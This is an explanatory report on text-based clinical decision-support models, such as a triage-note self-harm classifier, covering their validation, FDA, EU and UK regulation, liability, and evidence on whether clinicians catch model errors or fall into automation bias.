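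This problem mostly doesn't affect detection models, since care given after triage doesn't change whether the patient had already harmed themselves. But a flag could still change what nurses write. If nurses learn that certain words bring the mental health team quickly, they may use those words more often.

### Reporting standards

Readers can judge a validation only if the researchers describe it fully. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting standard with 27 main items, researchers should describe, among other things, where the data came from, how they defined and assessed the outcome, how they chose the sample size and how they handled missing data. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. If they examined whether performance differed between hospitals, they should report those results too. They should also describe how they addressed fairness,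 whether they involved patients and the public, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting standard, so a paper can follow it fully while describing a model that nobody has tested at a second hospital. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* overstates the standard's effect when it describes TRIPOD+AI as having made external validation essential.

TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, extends the standard to large language models, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Researchers should identify the exact model and version, give the prompts and settings, and explain how people judged the output. Another hospital can't reproduce a test of a system like the three-stage self-harm classifier if it runs a different model or changes a line of the prompt.

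PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, is a tool for judging whether a study's methods are sound. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. Both sets cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. If a study reports that its annotators could see the model's answers, it would satisfy a reporting standard on that point, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI should still mark it down.

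Reviewers' verdicts depend partly on how they interpret these questions. Shi and colleagues, who used the older PROBAST, rated a study's analysis at high risk of bias if it lacked validation or calibration, and at unclear risk if the data came from one centre. The definition of external validation matters just as much. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of models for infections in dialysis patients, reports that 14% of the models had external validation under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one. None had been validated prospectively or tested for its effect on patients.

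## Why decision-support tools are described as assistive

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. Its developers usually say it assists clinicians rather than replacing them. Chen, Conway and colleagues, for example, write that their self-harm models are mainly for public health surveillance and are not intended to replace clinicians' judgement. They also want hospitals to validate such models carefully before using them, particularly when a model comes from another institution.

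Decision-support tools are described as assistive for four reasons. Some concern patient safety and others the developer's incentives, and not all of them would still apply if good evidence from many hospitals supported the tool.

| Reason | Kind | If the model did well at many hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how accurate the model is at this hospital | Safety | Mostly disappears |
| A clinician can see and ask about what the note omits | Safety | Remains |
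| Someone must answer for the decision | Some of each | Remains, but it need not be the clinician |
| Regulators treat advice more lightly than directives | Incentive | Remains |

### Accuracy and missing information

The results at Latrobe and in Michigan show that the models' accuracy is uncertain. Until a hospital has tested an imported model on its own notes, having clinicians check each flag limits the harm from false alarms. It does much less about missed cases, which produce no flag to check.

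Good results from many hospitals would remove most of this uncertainty, but testing could also show that a model is consistently mediocre. The self-harm classifier misses about one case in five at Royal Melbourne, where researchers have measured its accuracy on hundreds of thousands of notes. If it missed the same share at 30 other hospitals, staff would know what to expect but still couldn't leave decisions to it. A developer who cites uncertainty should therefore be able to say what result would justify dropping the word "assistive".

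A more durable reason for calling these tools assistive is that they lack information the clinician has. Chen and colleagues give their system only the free text of the triage note, although the record also contains demographic and administrative details. A nurse can see that the patient is two years old, or drowsy, or letting a partner answer every question, and can ask how many tablets the patient took. Validation against labelled notes doesn't measure how much this extra information helps.

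A clinician who only rereads the note has little more information than the model had. This is an argument for having the clinician assess the patient rather than just read a flag and click "agree".

### Someone to answer for the decision

When a patient is harmed, the family and the hospital want someone who can explain the decision and change how things are done. People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to make it carefully, so accountability helps safety to some extent. Developers also benefit when the person held accountable works for another organization.

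Even with good evidence that a model works, someone must be responsible for its flags, but it need not be the clinician who saw them. Hospitals are already responsible for laboratory analysers that report results without a doctor confirming each one. A hospital could take responsibility for automated flags in the same way, provided it had tested the model and kept monitoring it. Accountability is a strong reason to name a responsible person or organisation, but a much weaker reason to make a clinician review every output.

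### The American exemption for decision support

The fourth reason is lighter regulation, which is easiest to see in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software for diagnosing or treating patients can count as a device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance, issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, is not binding, but it shows developers what the agency intends to enforce.

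Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
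4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs, and the third concerns its output. The FDA allows the software to offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not to give a specific diagnosis or instruction. The software also must not be meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement. The professional can be a doctor, nurse, psychologist or social worker. Software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt.

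None of the criteria sets a minimum accuracy. The government can bring exempt software back under device rules only if it finds, in a formal order, that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval first.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

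Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave only one recommendation failed the third criterion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to add artificial options to their tools even when clinical guidelines supported a single best option. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The National Law Review notes that the agency had defended some of the positions it has now relaxed as recently as January 2025.

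The FDA shows the limits of this tolerance by pairing each acceptable tool with a similar one that it would still regulate. Several pairs differ mainly in how soon someone has to act.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
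| One recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | A pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out, so a developer has to argue from the examples. The tolerance is also only a statement of what the FDA intends to enforce, so the agency could withdraw it without a change in the law.

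Software that supports urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the software fails the fourth criterion. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The agency placed this rule under the third criterion in 2022 and moved it to the fourth in the January 2026 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach has not changed and that it remains unclear when a decision is time-critical.

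Two of the FDA's examples are close to what a text model might do in an emergency department. The first is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, and alerts a professional. The FDA counts it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports an urgent decision. Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of the sepsis patients in Michigan, seems to fit this description.

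The other example is a stroke triage tool that uses a radiologist's reported findings and information collected on admission to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Its inputs are acceptable because it doesn't analyse the scan itself. It is still a device because its output is specific and the decision is urgent.

The FDA's time-critical group also includes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements, so the group is not limited to decisions needed within minutes.

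### A self-harm flag under the four criteria

A self-harm classifier that reads triage notes should meet the first two criteria because its input is text that a nurse wrote about a patient. Notes often include a pulse or blood pressure, but the FDA does not treat occasional measurements like these as a pattern. Whether the classifier meets the other two criteria depends on what the staff see and when they see it.

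| What staff see | When | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| "Self-harm: move up the queue" | At triage | A device, because it directs an urgent decision |
| "Self-harm likely" | At triage | Probably a device, like the sepsis alert |
| "Possible self-harm", with a list of assessments to consider | Before discharge | Possibly exempt, if staff can review the basis |

The last version might not need the list. If a mental health assessment is the only appropriate response to self-harm, the FDA's tolerance for single recommendations could cover a flag that suggests an assessment. A developer could argue that it is the only appropriate response, because Spittal and colleagues recommend a needs assessment for every patient treated for self-harm.

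The FDA's concern about the flag at triage is a lack of time, and it would have good grounds for calling the decision urgent, because some overdoses need treatment soon. Its position is arguably too strict, since notes from Royal Melbourne average 130 characters and take a few seconds to read. Few other kinds of decision support have a source that staff can check so quickly. But checking the note shows only whether this particular flag looks sensible. It doesn't tell the nurse how often the classifier is wrong about similar notes, and it doesn't help with a patient whom the classifier failed to flag.

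The model, threshold and error rate are the same in all three rows of the table, so wording and timing alone could decide whether the developer has to satisfy the FDA before selling the product. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, advises investors and product leaders that software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers "options rather than commands" and makes its reasoning clear enough to evaluate.

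The incentive to call a product assistive does some good. A developer who wants the exemption has to give staff time to think and show them why the software made its suggestion, and both should make errors easier to catch. But turning a command into a list of options is much easier than making a model more accurate, and it counts toward the exemption even if a busy nurse always picks the first option. Better evidence, even excellent results from 50 hospitals, wouldn't remove the incentive.

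### Training data that clinicians can judge

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA also addresses transfer between hospitals. It recommends that developers describe their data well enough for a professional to judge "whether the data is representative of their patient population", including details such as the collection sites, relevant subgroups, sex and ethnicity. Developers should also report their validation results, so that professionals can see how the software might perform on their own patients and which groups it has not been tested on. For each patient, the software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input.

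An example about mammography shows how much detail the FDA expects. The hypothetical software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options after a yearly mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, states its purpose and intended users, and summarizes its performance. The decision is not urgent, and the users have the time and training to assess the studies behind the recommendations. The software is still a device because professionals can't review the basis for its recommendations.

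The FDA gives three reasons for this. The developer has not adequately disclosed which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report. The developer has not shown which variables most influenced a recommendation. It has also given no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, such as how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. Without those details, a professional can't tell whether the results would apply elsewhere.

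The total number of sites can be misleading. If one hospital supplied 91,000 of the 100,000 cases and the other nine supplied only 1,000 each, the software would be close to a single-hospital model, and a professional could not tell that from reading "10 sites".

Suppose a company sold the Melbourne self-harm classifier to Latrobe and followed this advice by explaining that the training notes came from one city hospital with a mental health team on duty day and night, and that the researchers had left out children under nine. A doctor at Latrobe would see immediately that her hospital is different, but she could not work out from the description that sensitivity would be 0.73 instead of 0.79, or that PPV would drop for two years. Accuracy is hard to judge even from the notes themselves until someone labels them, and a written description contains far less information.

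Warnings about unexpected input might help more with individual patients. The classifier missed the patient whose note contained the misspelling "polupharmacy". A warning that the software could not interpret part of the note would have given the nurse a reason not to trust the low score. However, the software would have to display warnings for unflagged patients too, and in a busy department a message about every spelling mistake would soon become a nuisance.

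The FDA asks for disclosure here, which is a lower standard than proof that a model transfers. A developer could meet it by stating that the model was trained at one hospital and performed worse at another. If the software is then exempt, the FDA doesn't check whether it works at a third hospital, so the hospital buying it has to. It makes more sense for the hospital to test the software once, on labelled notes, than for each clinician to try to test it whenever a flag appears. The FDA itself warns developers against overloading users with information.

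### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, and involving a clinician does not make those requirements lighter. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must make it possible for people to oversee the system while it is in use and to override it. Those people should also be aware of automation bias.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the intended purpose determines whether a system for a use listed in Annex III of the Act is high-risk, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. Emergency patient triage is one of the listed uses, and the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department. Another example is a system that only warns a call-taker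 that a waiting emergency call may be life-threatening. It is high-risk even though the call-taker still decides what to do.

A developer can claim an exception for a system that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. Under the Commission's strict reading, scoring or ranking an input is more than a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a specific case is more than preparation. The exception also excludes profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's health. A self-harm score appears to fail on all of these points. A simpler tool might avoid the category, since the Commission leaves out software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords without evaluating the call. A program that only highlighted "self inflicted" in a note would be similar.

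Medical device law also applies. A flag meant to inform a patient's diagnosis or treatment would probably count as a medical device, and if an outside body must assess the device before sale, that requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act. If the flag isn't a device, or doesn't need that assessment, the Act's entry for emergency triage can still apply. Software that decides the order in which emergency patients are seen is therefore high-risk either way, but the rules for the two routes start to apply on different dates.

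The EU postponed both dates in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Kind of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

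Until then, hospitals and developers have no duty under Article 14. Systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

The Commission's guidelines were a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026, and could still change. During the negotiations, lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act with fewer direct duties, but the final text kept both sets of rules in parallel, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. A separate proposal to revise device law was still under discussion in June, when the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported on its progress.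 RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission wants to avoid placing medical software in a higher risk class when it has limited impact on patients. If that becomes law, European developers may gain an incentive, as American developers have, to describe their software's influence as small.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is still deciding on its rules. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an advisory commission in September 2025, and 761 people and organisations answered its call for evidence. Of these, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

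The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advisory recommendations on 10 September, and the government has said it will respond separately. One recommendation is staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to learner drivers' plates. Staged authorisation could tie how independently a tool may operate to the evidence for it, so that "assistive" would describe a stage rather than a permanent status. The Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients had asked for AI that supports clinicians without replacing them, and for clear accountability when things go wrong.

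Existing device law still covers medical software for now. The MHRA planned to adopt new pre-market rules for devices in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported.

### Liability and the blame for errors

Liability is less settled than regulation. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient can't sue the software and has to claim against a person or an organisation. It is much less clear how a court would divide responsibility among the clinician, the hospital and the developer. The taskforce was preparing a legal statement on harm caused by AI when Browne Jacobson wrote. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members agreed this lack of clarity was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare.

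The American guidance doesn't establish who is liable for a mistake either. It explains which products the FDA oversees, but someone can still be liable for a mistake involving a tool that is exempt from device rules.

Critics object that the assistive label can shift blame to clinicians, making them a "liability sink" who are held responsible whoever caused the error. If a doctor follows a wrong flag, the developer can point to the instruction to use her own judgement. If she overrides a correct flag, the warning is on record. If the software misses a patient, she may have been slightly less vigilant because no flag appeared, but the record won't include that.

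The self-harm classifier would make roughly 600 errors a year at Royal Melbourne. Most would do no harm, but a clinician might have to explain any of them, even though she had no say in choosing the software and no way to test it.

Clinicians have always worked with fallible information. A doctor who acts reasonably on a wrong laboratory result is not usually to blame for the laboratory's mistake, and the same could be true of a wrong flag from a decision-support tool. Calling a tool assistive doesn't decide a negligence claim by itself, since a court can also look at what the developer disclosed and what the hospital tested. Taking the clinician out of the decision wouldn't obviously help the patient, because the person best placed to notice that something was wrong would be gone, and the developer and the hospital could still blame each other.

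This reply is convincing when the clinician has the time, information and authority to disagree with the software. It fails when the hospital has cut staff on the assumption that the software will find the cases, or when a nurse must justify every override but can agree without giving a reason. It also depends on reviewers noticing a reasonable share of the errors they are shown, which experiments need to test.

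A fairer arrangement would divide responsibility according to what each party can control. The developer would be responsible for the accuracy of what it disclosed about the model and its training data. The hospital would be responsible for testing the model on its own notes, setting the threshold and giving staff enough time to review the flags. The clinician would be responsible for her judgement, given what she could reasonably have known about the patient. Hospitals can write much of this into contracts and local policies without waiting for the law, although a contract between a hospital and a developer can't determine how a court will judge the clinician.

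## Whether clinicians catch the model's errors

Clinician review makes a text model safer only if clinicians notice its mistakes. How much review can help depends on whether clinicians assess every patient or only those the model flags, and on how strongly the model's output influences their judgement.

### Two ways to combine a classifier and a clinician

The self-harm classifier has a sensitivity of 0.73 at Latrobe. Suppose that the clinicians who see patients after triage recognise 90% of the self-harm cases they assess (an invented figure). If they assess only the patients whom the classifier flags, both have to recognise a case, so joint sensitivity is the product of the two:

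0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66

If clinicians assess everyone, and either they or the classifier can raise the alarm, the hospital misses a case only when both miss it:

1 − (0.27 × 0.10) = 0.97

The table also includes false alarms, with counts given per 100,000 Latrobe notes. The counts are based on the assumptions that clinicians wrongly suspect self-harm in 0.2% of patients who have not self-harmed and dismiss four in five of the classifier's false flags.

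| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.73 | 459 | 507 |
| Clinicians alone | 0.90 | 170 | 197 |
| Clinicians assess only flagged patients | 0.66 | 583 | 101 |
| Either can raise the alarm | 0.97 | 46 | 703 |

If clinicians review only the patients the classifier flags, they raise the fewest false alarms but miss more than three times as many cases as they would without a classifier. If either a clinician or the classifier can raise the alarm, there are about 500 more false alarms than clinicians would raise alone, which is a small burden if each takes a few minutes to resolve. A hospital that adds flags to its ordinary care is close to this second arrangement. If it starts using the flags to decide whom to assess, it moves towards the first, which is worse, even if a clinician still reviews every flag.

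The figure of 0.97 also assumes that clinicians are as good at finding the cases the classifier missed as they are at finding the rest. More generally,

joint sensitivity = Se × a + (1 − Se) × b

where a is the share of correctly flagged cases that clinicians act on, and b is the share of the classifier's missed cases that they find themselves. Automation bias lowers b, because staff who trust the classifier may ask an unflagged patient fewer questions. Even if they act on every correct flag, joint sensitivity drops below the clinicians' own 0.90 once b is below 0.63. The hospital would then find more cases without the classifier.

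A clinician and a model can also both be wrong without automation bias, because some cases are hard for both. A patient who jumped but says she fell misleads both the nurse and a classifier that reads the nurse's note. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want each hospital to measure how often such errors coincide before adopting a language model. Clinicians judge a set of cases unaided, the model judges the same cases, and the hospital compares both with an agreed correct answer. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many.

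Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Self-harm detection would be even harder to audit. If errors at Latrobe were independent, annotators would have to label 100,000 notes to find about 46 cases that both the classifier and the clinicians had missed.

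### Physicians given wrong written advice

Several recent studies tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model. In one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan studied 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

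NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians offered flawed advice from a model scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of each group did so.

The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell from these scores whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice. Part of the gap is the benefit that good advice gave the other group, and only the rest is harm from bad advice.

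In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 written questions, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a language-model system, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Showing the basis for a recommendation, which the FDA requires of exempt software, can evidently make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

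If a missing flag influenced clinicians at Latrobe as much as CORA's wrong answers influenced these physicians, the clinicians would find 0.90 × 0.65, or 58%, of the cases the classifier missed. Joint sensitivity would then be 0.89, slightly worse than with no classifier. A missing flag is probably less persuasive than a written answer with citations, so the true effect may be smaller. None of these trials measured it, because they tested wrong advice that physicians could see, whereas the classifier's most serious errors are missed cases, which produce no warning.

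Physicians seem to do worse when checking a draft than when defending an answer of their own. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. According to the medical reference service epocrates, they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. This was a simulation, but it resembles a common form of clinician review, in which someone reads finished text and clicks to approve it.

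In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, which used the text of admission records, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of this gain disappeared when the suggestions were biased. The physicians who benefit most from a model may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Ways to keep clinicians alert

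Warnings can help clinicians catch a model's errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a coloured rating for each case, averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating depends on the other models not making the same mistake, and the benchmark figure could mislead clinicians at a new hospital. For example, the self-harm classifier finds 79% of cases in Melbourne, but that figure would be wrong for nurses at Latrobe.

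Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, which should make their errors more independent of the model's. The evidence on this is mixed. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies posted by the health information forum HIFA, found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the output together.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians, average accuracy was 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that chance could explain. The clinician's diagnoses also influenced the model. Amoei and colleagues report that in a sample of 58 cases, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A second opinion that mostly copies the first gives no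 protection against errors, whether it comes from the clinician or the model.

Having clinicians make their own judgment before they see the model's output may still be safer for rare, serious conditions, even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat, because staff then have to consider self-harm in patients the model hasn't flagged.

### Evidence from images

Experiments with images show the same bias, but how often it causes harm varies widely. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without a model's help, they were 73% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Adding visual explanations of the model's predictions should have exposed the bias, but accuracy was still 9 points below the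 baseline, and the 2-point improvement could have been due to chance.

The largest effect comes from a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

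In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, pathologists reading tissue samples seldom adopted the model's errors. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in only 12 of them. Its error rate was about 2%, while the mammogram suggestions were wrong 30% of the time by design. Trials with many planted errors therefore exaggerate the total harm a good model would do, but they can still show what happens when it is wrong.

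Imaging studies are an imperfect guide to whether clinicians catch errors in models that read notes. A nurse who doubts a flag can reread the triage note, but a radiologist may have no quick way to settle a doubtful shadow. The trials with written advice are also an imperfect guide, because they used long cases and fluent explanations, while a self-harm flag comes with no explanation.

### Language-model support in Nairobi clinics

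The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the clinician has typed for mistakes. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert stops the clinician until they acknowledge it. Clinicians see all the patients and make all the decisions.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Fuller notes may explain some of the reduction, since the reviewers judged the visits from the notes and the tool prompted clinicians to fill gaps in them.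 When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics.

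The tool again improved the written record, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. The trial rules out a large benefit to patients within two weeks but not a small one. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and Penda already ran regular audits and gave staff feedback, which left less to improve.

### Ignored alerts

In the Nairobi trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Because clinicians rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, they must have followed it fully or partly in at least 484 of those 716. Only 42 alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, too few to show how reliably clinicians reject it.

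These clinicians therefore often failed to use good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. One cause is alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many unhelpful alerts stop paying attention to any of them. During testing, AI Consult raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda raised the threshold. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low.

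Unneeded output wastes time even when nobody has to respond to it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the replies an AI tool drafted for them. The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

At its current threshold, the self-harm classifier should cause little alert fatigue, because Latrobe would get about 11 flags a week and seven in ten would be correct. But a hospital that lowers the threshold to catch more cases will get more false alarms, and the resulting fatigue can cancel the gain. For example, if sensitivity is 0.73 and staff act on 95% of correct flags, they act on 0.73 × 0.95, or 69%, of cases. If a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 0.85 but the extra false alarms reduce the share of correct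 flags they act on to 80%, they act on 68% of cases.

### Loss of skill

Relying on a model for a long time could also lower clinicians' own sensitivity, which is 0.90 in the calculations above. The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopy, another imaging task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it for other procedures. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

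In Nairobi, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were learning from the tool. They may have learned better medicine, or only how to write notes that avoid a red alert. Testing them with the tool switched off would show which. For a self-harm classifier, such a test should include patients whose notes the classifier would not flag, because those patients depend entirely on the staff's own skill.

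### Noticing that a model is failing at one hospital

A clinician may catch individual wrong flags without noticing that an imported model makes errors more often at her hospital than it did elsewhere. A change in the error rate is much harder to notice than a single error.

The self-harm classifier had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.71 at Latrobe. It would have been 0.82 if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity had been the same there as in Melbourne. Latrobe would get about 560 flags a year. If 40 nurses (an invented number) shared them equally, each would see 14 a year, of which four would be wrong instead of two or three. It takes about 106 flags to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a PPV of 0.71 from one of 0.82. One nurse would need more than seven years to see that many, while the whole department would see them in ten weeks. To detect the drop, someone has to collect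 all the nurses' results and know what PPV to expect.

The fall in sensitivity would be even harder to notice. Latrobe would miss about 147 cases a year instead of 114, and the missed patients would look the same on the screen as the thousands the classifier correctly left unflagged.

Staff can notice a failure that changes their workload. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that one sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic and that its hospital temporarily switched it off. But at Latrobe, the number of flags from the self-harm classifier would have looked normal. It was only about 7% higher than it would have been with Melbourne's accuracy, because a drop in correct flags partly offset the additional false alarms.

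People can learn when to trust a model if they find out whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of 74 earlier studies of people working with AI gave participants this feedback. Emergency staff can usually tell from a short conversation that the classifier has flagged a patient wrongly, but they may never hear about a patient it missed who then went home.

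Clinicians' complaints are good evidence of sudden or obvious faults, such as flags on the wrong patients, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the model works. Only monitoring with labelled local notes can establish that, and someone has to be responsible for it. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that interviewees commonly described models whose performance had drifted or differed between groups of patients. A hospital that treats each clinician's review as its safeguard may not assign anyone to check the model's performance across patients.

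### Oversight as an excuse for weak tools

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assign people tasks that the evidence suggests people can't perform reliably. Such policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can cite the human check to defend an algorithm it would otherwise have to reject. They also shift blame for errors to the people who operate the tool.

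Much of this applies to hospitals. American regulators regulate software less strictly if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. But physicians approved two thirds of the faulty message drafts, so some reviews provide little protection.

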